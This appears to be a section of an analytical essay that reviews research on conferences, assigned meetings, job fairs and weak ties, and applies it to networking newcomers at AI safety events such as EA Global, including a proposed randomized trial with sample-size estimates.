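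If newcomers benefit by improving their work, the benefit depends on what they bring. The physicist could take a draft on dangerous capabilities to an unconference or a workshop and leave with a list of things to fix. Many attendees at EA Global have only a career plan to discuss, so they would have to get this kind of benefit from criticism of the plan.

### A week at a Gordon conference

Gordon Research Conferences are much closer in size to an alignment workshop. Between 80 and 150 scientists spend a week at a remote site, usually sleeping in campus dormitories and eating together. Everyone attends the same talks, and the organisers keep afternoons free for informal activities. Scientists have to apply with a summary of their research, which other researchers review.

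Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied 1,254 people who attended 15 of these conferences, all in biology, between 1992 and 1995. They had first hoped to compare scientists who attended with those who were accepted but stayed away. The organisers' privacy concerns ruled that out.

CEA could make this comparison itself, because it knows which approved applicants cancelled and often why. People who cancelled because they caught flu the day before would make a comparison group almost as good as people whose conference was cancelled by a hurricane, but those who cancelled because they had just started a new job would make a poor one.

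Chai and Freeman searched a database of about nine million authors for biologists who resembled each attendee but hadn't gone. From those who had published on the same topics in the previous five years, they chose the one or two closest in years of experience and in number of papers, collaborators and citations. The resulting 2,016 non-attendees had records much like the attendees' in both level and trend before the conference. Chai and Freeman then compared how each group's collaborations changed.

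Matching of this kind can't account for differences in motivation, such as one biologist being eager to start something new while her match was content to carry on. To address this, Chai and Freeman also tried to predict attendance from distance to the venue, career stage and similarity to the average attendee. This method works only if these factors affect later collaboration solely through attendance. That is doubtful for career stage, since a new professor has reasons to look for co-authors whether or not she attends.

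After the conference, collaboration with other attendees rose by 9.4% among people who had never published with anyone there and by 19.5% among those who had. This seems at odds with the Isaac study, in which the clearest loss was of new co-authors. But Chai and Freeman found that people were more likely to attend if their collaborators would be there. Some of them may have already planned another paper and gone to Gordon partly to work on it, in which case the estimate attributes to the conference work that would have happened anyway. The Isaac estimate avoids this problem because the hurricane was unrelated to who had plans.

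Older scientists were more likely to attend, but junior ones gained more collaborations. People who lived closer to the venue also gained more, perhaps because they helped to organise the conference or because visitors stayed on to work with them. If the same holds in AI safety, a newcomer in Berkeley or London would gain more than one in Warsaw, even if both could afford to attend.

*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* studied scientists who served together on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Because scientists served at different times, the paper could compare pairs who had already met on a panel with pairs who hadn't yet. Pairs cited each other more after they met. The effect lasted up to ten years and grew with the number of meetings. If meeting had only made the scientists aware of each other, further meetings should have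 added little. A conference series that brings the same people back may therefore do more for relationships than one that invites new people each year, though it would also leave fewer places for newcomers.

### In person or online

Both Isaac studies compare a conference with no conference, so they can't show how much of the conference's effect an online meeting would have preserved. They do suggest that email and a printed programme, which every participant had in 2012, did not fully substitute for the conference.

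Better communication still helps people who are far apart. Campos and colleagues cite research showing that the arrival of Bitnet, an early computer network, led to many more papers by authors at different institutions. They also cite evidence that cheaper flights increased collaboration. These findings are compatible if people use trips to find partners and then do most of the work remotely. At one fully remote company, an in-person retreat increased online communication between colleagues afterwards, although pairs from different demographic groups benefited less.

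CEA's own figures can't isolate the effect of attending in person. In London in 2021, people who came in person reported about four times as many new connections as those who joined online. But people willing to give up a weekend and pay for travel are probably keener to begin with, so selection bias is again a problem. Comparing conferences from 2019 with their online versions in 2020 doesn't isolate the effect either, because the pandemic changed people's work and job prospects at the same time.

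A fairer test would start with approved applicants who can't afford to travel. CEA could give everyone in this group an online place, pay for a random half to come in person, and compare the two halves' jobs two years later. In 2024, CEA refused travel money to 360 people who had been approved for the Bay Area or London conferences and then didn't come. With 180 people in each half, the trial would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who found relevant work, but it would probably miss a rise to 12%.

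### How far the results carry over to AI safety

The conferences in these studies differ from AI safety events in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

| | APSA meeting | Gordon conferences | EA Global | FAR.AI's alignment workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied, or example | 2012 | 1992–95 | London, 2025 | London, 2026 |
| People | About 6,000 expected | 80 to 150 | 1,596 | Over 200 |
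| Length | Four days | A week | A weekend | Two days |
| Who takes part | Mostly people with a paper or a role in a session | Researchers whose summaries pass review | Approved applicants, many without research to present | Invited or selected researchers |
| Outcome measured | Joint papers, citations | Joint papers | Connections reported by attendees | Attendance |

In the Isaac data, the storm mainly prevented collaborations between people who already worked on related topics. This suggests that workshops are better than EA Global at producing collaborations, because most pairs of people at EA Global don't work on related topics.

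An event's size and length also matter. Someone who has 20 proper conversations meets about 0.3% of the people at a conference of 6,000, and 17% at a Gordon conference of 120. Over a week of shared meals at Gordon, she will also talk to many of them more than once. A two-day workshop for 200 people lies somewhere in between, but its guests have much less time than those at Gordon to get from an introduction to a plan for joint work, so the effect per person could be smaller.

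The age of the data supports the same conclusion. The biologists at the Gordon conferences of the early 1990s had no video calls or online directories, and today they could look up much of what they learned there about other people's work. People who miss an AI safety event can watch the recordings, fill in a census that employers read, or ask someone for a call.

On the other hand, political scientists who missed the New Orleans meeting still had their departments, their journals and next year's meeting. Many had been to APSA before, so the Isaac studies mostly estimate the effect of missing one conference in a long series. A first conference might matter far more to someone who lives far from anyone in the field. Junior biologists and little-known political scientists gained more than their peers, which also suggests a larger effect on newcomers, but they all already had a place in research.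 Someone still deciding whether to leave physics might respond quite differently.

A conference might produce many more job leads than co-authors, because co-authors have to want the same project and find months to work on it together, while somebody with no wish to collaborate can pass on a job lead in a single email. But a hire may only displace another applicant, whereas writing a paper together doesn't stop anyone else from writing one.

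As a rough illustration, suppose a conference raised people's chances of getting a job by 18%, the same as the increase in their chances of writing a joint paper. In a group where 10% would find AI safety work within a year anyway, this would mean 1.8 extra jobs per 100 attendees, each costing CEA about $72,000 at EA Global's 2024 net cost. In a group of beginners with a 2% chance, each extra job would cost about $360,000. The true difference between the two groups is probably smaller, because junior people seem to gain more in percentage terms. Both figures would be too low if, as in political science in 2012, employers would have filled most of those jobs without the conference.

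## Experiments on who meets whom

Studies of a conference cancelled by a hurricane can't isolate the effect of a single meeting, because the cancellation removed every talk, lunch and introduction at once. To measure that effect, researchers have to assign who meets whom at random.

### Shared rooms at Harvard

In November 2011, Harvard Medical School invited researchers to compete for $50,000 grants to find new uses for medical imaging. At least one member of each team had to attend one of three evening events a few weeks before the deadline. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues turned these events into a trial, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned 402 participants to four rooms a night, with 28 to 43 people in each. Half the people in a room stood beside posters about a medical problem they wanted to solve, while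 the other half walked around and talked to them. The two halves swapped roles after 45 minutes.

Everyone later received a booklet with all participants' posters and contact details, so two people in different rooms could still find each other. The trial therefore measured how much meeting in person adds to having a good directory.

Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together. Of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms, 33 (about 0.16%) did. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that sharing a room increased the likelihood of applying together by 75%. If it had made no difference, about 11 of the same-room pairs would have applied together, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. In the basic analysis, the increase is significant only at the 10% level. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but its estimate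 and standard error imply a range from slightly below zero to about 150%.

The extra applications came from people working in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Pairs | Applied together after sharing a room | Applied together from different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
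| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

This is a little surprising, because two neurologists in the same university system should already know more about each other than a neurologist and an oncologist do. Boudreau and colleagues suggest researchers knew less than one might think about what their close colleagues wanted to work on. People with a common background may also find it easier to turn a conversation into a proposal, and changing clinical area is hard.

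But of the several characteristics of pairs that the researchers tested, only shared clinical area clearly mattered. An earlier draft, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, also reported larger effects for past co-authors and for pairs that included a woman, but neither result was significant in the published version. Only 20 same-area pairs applied together, so the finding about clinical area also needs a replication, and there doesn't seem to be one.

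Having published together before raised a pair's chance of a joint application by about 12 percentage points, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room. Two thirds of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended the events. Sharing a room led to more joint applications, but reviewers gave them about the same scores as applications from other pairs.

### Six years of publications

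Applying for a grant takes fairly little commitment, and many applications lead to no research. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, therefore followed 15,817 pairs from the same experiment for six years to see who published together. They also had electronic badge data on which participants interacted during the event.

Lane and colleagues estimated that pairs who interacted and had some interests in common went on to write 1.2 more papers together, while pairs from the same field wrote 0.98 fewer. The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Any two members of Harvard's medical faculty have about a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year, so it would be very surprising if one evening led every suitable pair who talked to write an extra paper.

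The second result seems to contradict the first study, in which sharing a clinical area helped. Lane and colleagues distinguish people's fields (their training) from their interests (the topics they pursue). A neurologist and an oncologist who both study ageing share an interest but not a field. They conclude that shared knowledge matters more for collaborations that start soon after a meeting than for later ones. Perhaps two people with the same training can write an application within weeks, but have less to teach each other over six years.

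Researchers who meet may also become rivals. Pairs from the same field who interacted cited each other's work about three to seven times less than pairs from more distant fields who hadn't interacted. Because the two groups differed both in how close their fields were and in whether they had interacted, the comparison doesn't show that talking to someone in the same field reduces citations.

If the pattern holds in AI safety, the physicist might find it easiest to write a joint grant application with another physicist who tests models. A biologist who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might be a better long-term partner, because the two would be interested in the same problem but have different training.

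### Assigned groups at Scialog

Some organisers routinely decide whom people meet. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA), an American funder, runs Scialog, a series of three-day conferences for about 50 early-career scientists and ten senior ones. An algorithm assigns them to groups of three or four and to groups of eight to ten. At the end they form their own teams and submit proposals, of which RCSA funds five to eight.

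Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of social interaction*, analysed the first conference in each of four series. They measured how much contact each pair had had by adding up

2*T* / *N*

over the sessions that both people attended, where *T* is the length of the session and *N* the number of people in it. Half an hour alone together counts as 30 minutes, but half an hour in a group of four counts as 15, because each person gets less time to talk. Pairs who later teamed up had 63% more contact by this measure than pairs who didn't. The difference was equivalent to an extra 15 minutes in a group of four.

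The algorithm might have put people together who would have teamed up anyway. Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues' *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, addresses this. The groups weren't random, but the algorithm produced many schedules that were about equally good, and RCSA could have used any of them. For one conference, the researchers calculated how much contact the eventual teammates would have had under 2,500 of these alternatives. The real schedule gave them more contact than over 99% of the alternatives. The few exceptions all used the same small groups as the real conference.

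The 2,500 schedules combine only 50 ways of forming small groups with 50 ways of forming large ones, so they are weaker evidence than 2,500 independent schedules would be. If RCSA had picked one of 50 small-group plans at random, it would have had about a 2% chance of picking the one that best suited the eventual teams. That is reasonably strong evidence that the small groups led people to team up, but much weaker than the paper's significance level of one in 100,000 implies.

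Among pairs who hadn't known each other before, those who shared a small group were 8.7 times as likely to team up as those who could have shared one under another schedule but didn't (odds of 0.15 and 0.017). This effect is far larger than the 75% at Harvard, but a Scialog group has three or four people instead of about 35, and participants come to form teams and must do so within days to get the money. Zajdela and colleagues warn that a chat beside the coffee machine may work differently. Contact also mattered less at a conference for astronomers, who knew each other better at the start, and it had no significant effect on which proposals won funding.

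The researchers then modelled how the chance *P* that two people will team up changes over a conference. In the simplest version,

d*P*/d*t* = *S* (*I*/*I*<sub>max</sub>)(1 − *P*) − *W P* (1 − *I*/*I*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *I* is the intensity of their contact at that moment and *I*<sub>max</sub> is its maximum. *S* sets how fast the chance rises while they talk, and *W* sets how fast it fades once they stop. In this version two people eventually forget each other completely. A version with a memory fitted the data better. In that version, if their contact is intense enough for long enough, *P* settles at a higher level and stays there after they part. Otherwise it returns to its starting level. This model fitted better than seven simpler ones at all four conferences, though less decisively at the one for astronomers.

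If there is such a threshold, one good half-hour meeting could be worth more than six five-minute chats. The fit doesn't prove that the threshold exists, because the researchers compared the model only with those seven alternatives, and nobody deliberately varied the length of the meetings.

### Three people at once

Many teams have more than two members, and a project may need all of them in the same conversation. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) compared the 52 teams of three that formed at these Scialogs with the 113,908 other possible trios. It measured contact as the length of a session divided by the number of people in it, so half an hour in a group of three counts as ten minutes. The table shows how much ten minutes of contact multiplied the odds that three people became a team.

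| Who had met | Odds of becoming a team multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All three, in the same group | 22 |
| Each pair, but at different times | About 13 |
| Two of the three pairs, at different times | About 7 |
| One pair only | 2.4 |

Even with the largest effect, the chance remains small. In the model, it is about one in 20,000 for a trio with no contact and roughly one in 900 after half an hour together. Zajdela and Landry also say that these results aren't causal evidence, since they didn't repeat the comparison with alternative schedules. Still, based on these figures, a single meeting of the physicist, a biologist and a funder seems worth arranging if all three are interested in the same project, although Swapcard makes it easier to book three separate meetings.

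RCSA's *Virtual vs. In-Person Conferences?* (2025) summarises an analysis of five online and four in-person Scialog conferences with 573 participants in all. Time in an assigned group had a similar effect on team formation in both settings, but online conferences were only about half as effective at building a community. RCSA's staff think assigned groups mattered more online because people had few chances to meet over meals. An online happy hour had mixed success, partly because participants were tired after a day of video calls. The online conferences took place in different years from the in-person ones and during a pandemic, so the format wasn't the only difference.

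Since the pandemic, RCSA has told participants before the conference who will be in their small groups. They look each other up and arrive with project ideas. RCSA thinks this helps, though it hasn't published a test that isolates this change.

### When nobody assigns partners

People at a networking event don't necessarily meet new people if left to themselves. For *Do people mix at mixers?*, Ingram and Morris (2007) gave electronic name tags to about 100 business people at an evening party and recorded who talked to whom. Most guests had said beforehand that they wanted to meet new people, but they were much more likely to talk to any given friend than to any given stranger. However, they talked to people of a different sex, race or profession about as readily as to people like themselves.

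According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, many guests made fewer new contacts than they had intended but valued the chance to strengthen existing relationships. For someone with a hundred acquaintances in AI safety, turning a few of them into close colleagues may be the best use of an evening. The physicist knows nobody, and many of the people she could meet will be busy with their friends.

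One party of executives is weak evidence of how people would behave at a safety social at NeurIPS, but the study suggests why organisers shouldn't rely on guests' intentions to meet new people. A guest may sincerely want to meet newcomers and still spend the evening with two former colleagues, because joining them takes no effort.

### Job fairs

None of these experiments counted how many people found jobs. The most similar trials that did were of job fairs, where employers and job-seekers meet for a day. In *Job Fairs*, Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2017) invited a random selection of young job-seekers and employers to fairs in Ethiopia. The fairs led directly to only about one hire for every ten firms that attended.

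The reason seems to have been that both sides expected too much. Job-seekers hoped for higher wages than firms would pay, and firms hoped for more experienced candidates than they met. After the fairs, both lowered their expectations and searched harder through other channels. A later version of the paper, *Matching Frictions and Distorted Beliefs*, reports that this eventually improved employment among less educated job-seekers.

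Emily Beam (2016), in *Do job fairs matter?*, found something similar in the Philippines. She gave randomly chosen people in rural areas an incentive to attend a fair for jobs abroad. Attending made them more likely to hold a formal job in their own country, apparently because they had started looking for work farther from home, but not noticeably more likely to emigrate.

A count of the hires made at these fairs would have missed most of their effect. Counting hires at EA Global could miss effects too. A physicist who learns there that testing teams want people with more programming experience may spend six months gaining it and then get a job with a team she never met. CEA's follow-up survey would come too early to record the job. Attendees might also see a fair as a failure if it made them more realistic without helping them find work, even though it saved them time.

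The Ethiopian and Philippine job-seekers were mostly looking for ordinary jobs in markets with many employers. An AI safety candidate has far fewer employers to choose from, so a single meeting with one may matter more. But these trials assigned people to groups at random and tracked their later employment, which no study of an AI safety event has done.

### Weak ties on LinkedIn

The largest experiment on contacts and jobs took place on LinkedIn rather than at an event. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts, and the company regularly tests variations of its algorithm on random groups of users. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used several of these tests, which covered more than 20 million people over five years. Some versions of the algorithm suggested more weak ties, such as people who shared few contacts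 with the user. The researchers looked at whether users moved to companies where their new contacts worked.

Granovetter's idea held up, with a qualification. When the researchers measured the strength of a tie by the number of shared contacts, the chance of a job move rose and then fell as that number increased, so moderately weak ties helped most. The weakest ties did best when strength was measured by how often two people interacted. Weak ties helped more in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, which would include most AI safety work, while strong ties helped more in other industries.

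The initial rise makes sense, because a stranger with no shared contacts may have little reason to help. The experiment shows that the pattern of people's contacts affects where they work. But a LinkedIn contact can be someone the user has never spoken to, so the experiment can't show what half an hour of conversation adds.

### Booked meetings, random pairs and mixed groups

A booked one-on-one solves the problem that Ingram and Morris found, because the physicist and a stranger have both agreed to meet at a set time and place. But she still has to find the right stranger. The Scialog and Harvard studies suggest that organisers could do some of that searching for her, especially if she has too few contacts to know whom to ask.

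Pairing people at random would waste most of the meetings at a conference as varied as EA Global. If half of the attendees worked on AI safety, both people would work on it in only a quarter of the pairs. At the rates seen at Harvard, 1,000 pairs would produce about nine extra joint applications if the partners shared a specialty and none if they didn't. Organisers would do better to choose a set of suitable partners for each person and then pick from it at random.

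Joint applications are a narrow outcome, though, since job leads can also come from people in other specialties. A conference could reasonably put people in small groups by subject to encourage research, and leave meals and other breaks for wider mixing.

The evidence on mixing junior and senior people is weaker. At Harvard, about 0.30% of pairs of a postdoctoral researcher and someone of another rank applied together after sharing a room, compared with 0.09% of those in different rooms. But this is based on 15 joint applications, and the difference from other pairs wasn't significant. The higher rate among those who shared a room may also reflect the rules, since a postdoc needed someone with a faculty post to lead an application for one of the main grants.

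Scialog's measure of contact allows a rough comparison between a one-on-one and a mixed group. In 30 minutes alone with a senior researcher, the physicist gets 30 minutes of contact. If two other newcomers join them, each of the three gets 15 minutes, for a total of 45. With eight newcomers, each gets under seven minutes and the total rises only to about 53, so most of the gain comes from the first two or three extra people. But if contact has a lasting effect only above some threshold, 15 minutes each might be too little, and the larger total would then be worth less than the one-on-one.

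### A trial at EA Global

CEA could test the effect of assigned meetings with a trial across its three EA Global conferences in a year. Suppose 500 newcomers to AI safety agree to take part, and about 100 experienced people at each conference volunteer for five meetings each. For each newcomer, the organisers choose six volunteers she hasn't met who work on a related problem. They draw three of the six at random, book a half-hour meeting with each on Swapcard, and tell both people why they might want to talk. The newcomer can see all six profiles and may contact the other three herself.

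This produces 1,500 pairs with an assigned meeting and 1,500 without. Because every newcomer is in three pairs of each kind, ambition can't explain a difference between the two sets. Nobody loses the chance to meet anyone, so the trial would avoid the objection that stopped the economists from deleting job candidates' signals at random.

A year later, CEA would show each person the list of names and ask what had come of each contact. The main outcome would be whether the two had applied for a grant or done research together, or whether one had given the other a job, a work trial or an introduction that led to either. CEA could check many of these answers against papers, grant announcements and LinkedIn. It should also ask about applications and changes of plan, since the main effects in the job-fair trials were on these.

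To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, a trial needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

pairs in each group. The first two rows of this table use the rates from Harvard, and the third uses invented ones.

| Outcome | Without a meeting | With a meeting | Pairs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint application, any two people | 0.16% | 0.28% | About 24,000 |
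| Joint application, same specialty | 0.4% | 1.3% | About 1,500 |
| Any contact in the sixth month afterwards | 3% | 10% | About 190 |

The first row shows why Boudreau and colleagues' overall result was so uncertain, and why CEA shouldn't pair people without regard to their work. A trial that did this would probably need more meetings than two conferences the size of EA Global London would provide.

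The figure of 1,500 pairs in the second row is based on everyone turning up. At EAGxAustralasia, many assigned buddies never met. If only 70% of the pairs met, the difference would shrink and CEA would need about twice as many pairs, which would take two years of conferences. The same people also appear in several pairs, so the results would be somewhat less precise than the formula implies. A pilot with 65 newcomers at one conference would be enough for the third row. CEA would also learn from it how many people keep their appointments before committing to the full trial.

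To learn whether assigned meetings help newcomers find more work in total, CEA would have to assign meetings to some newcomers and not to others. Comparing pairs would not show this, because an assigned meeting might only replace one that the newcomer would have booked herself. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who find relevant work within a year, CEA would need about 680 people in each group. It would also have to ask the volunteers to take the assigned meetings on top of their usual number. Otherwise the newcomers without assigned meetings would find fewer free slots than before, and the assigned meetings would look more effective than they were.
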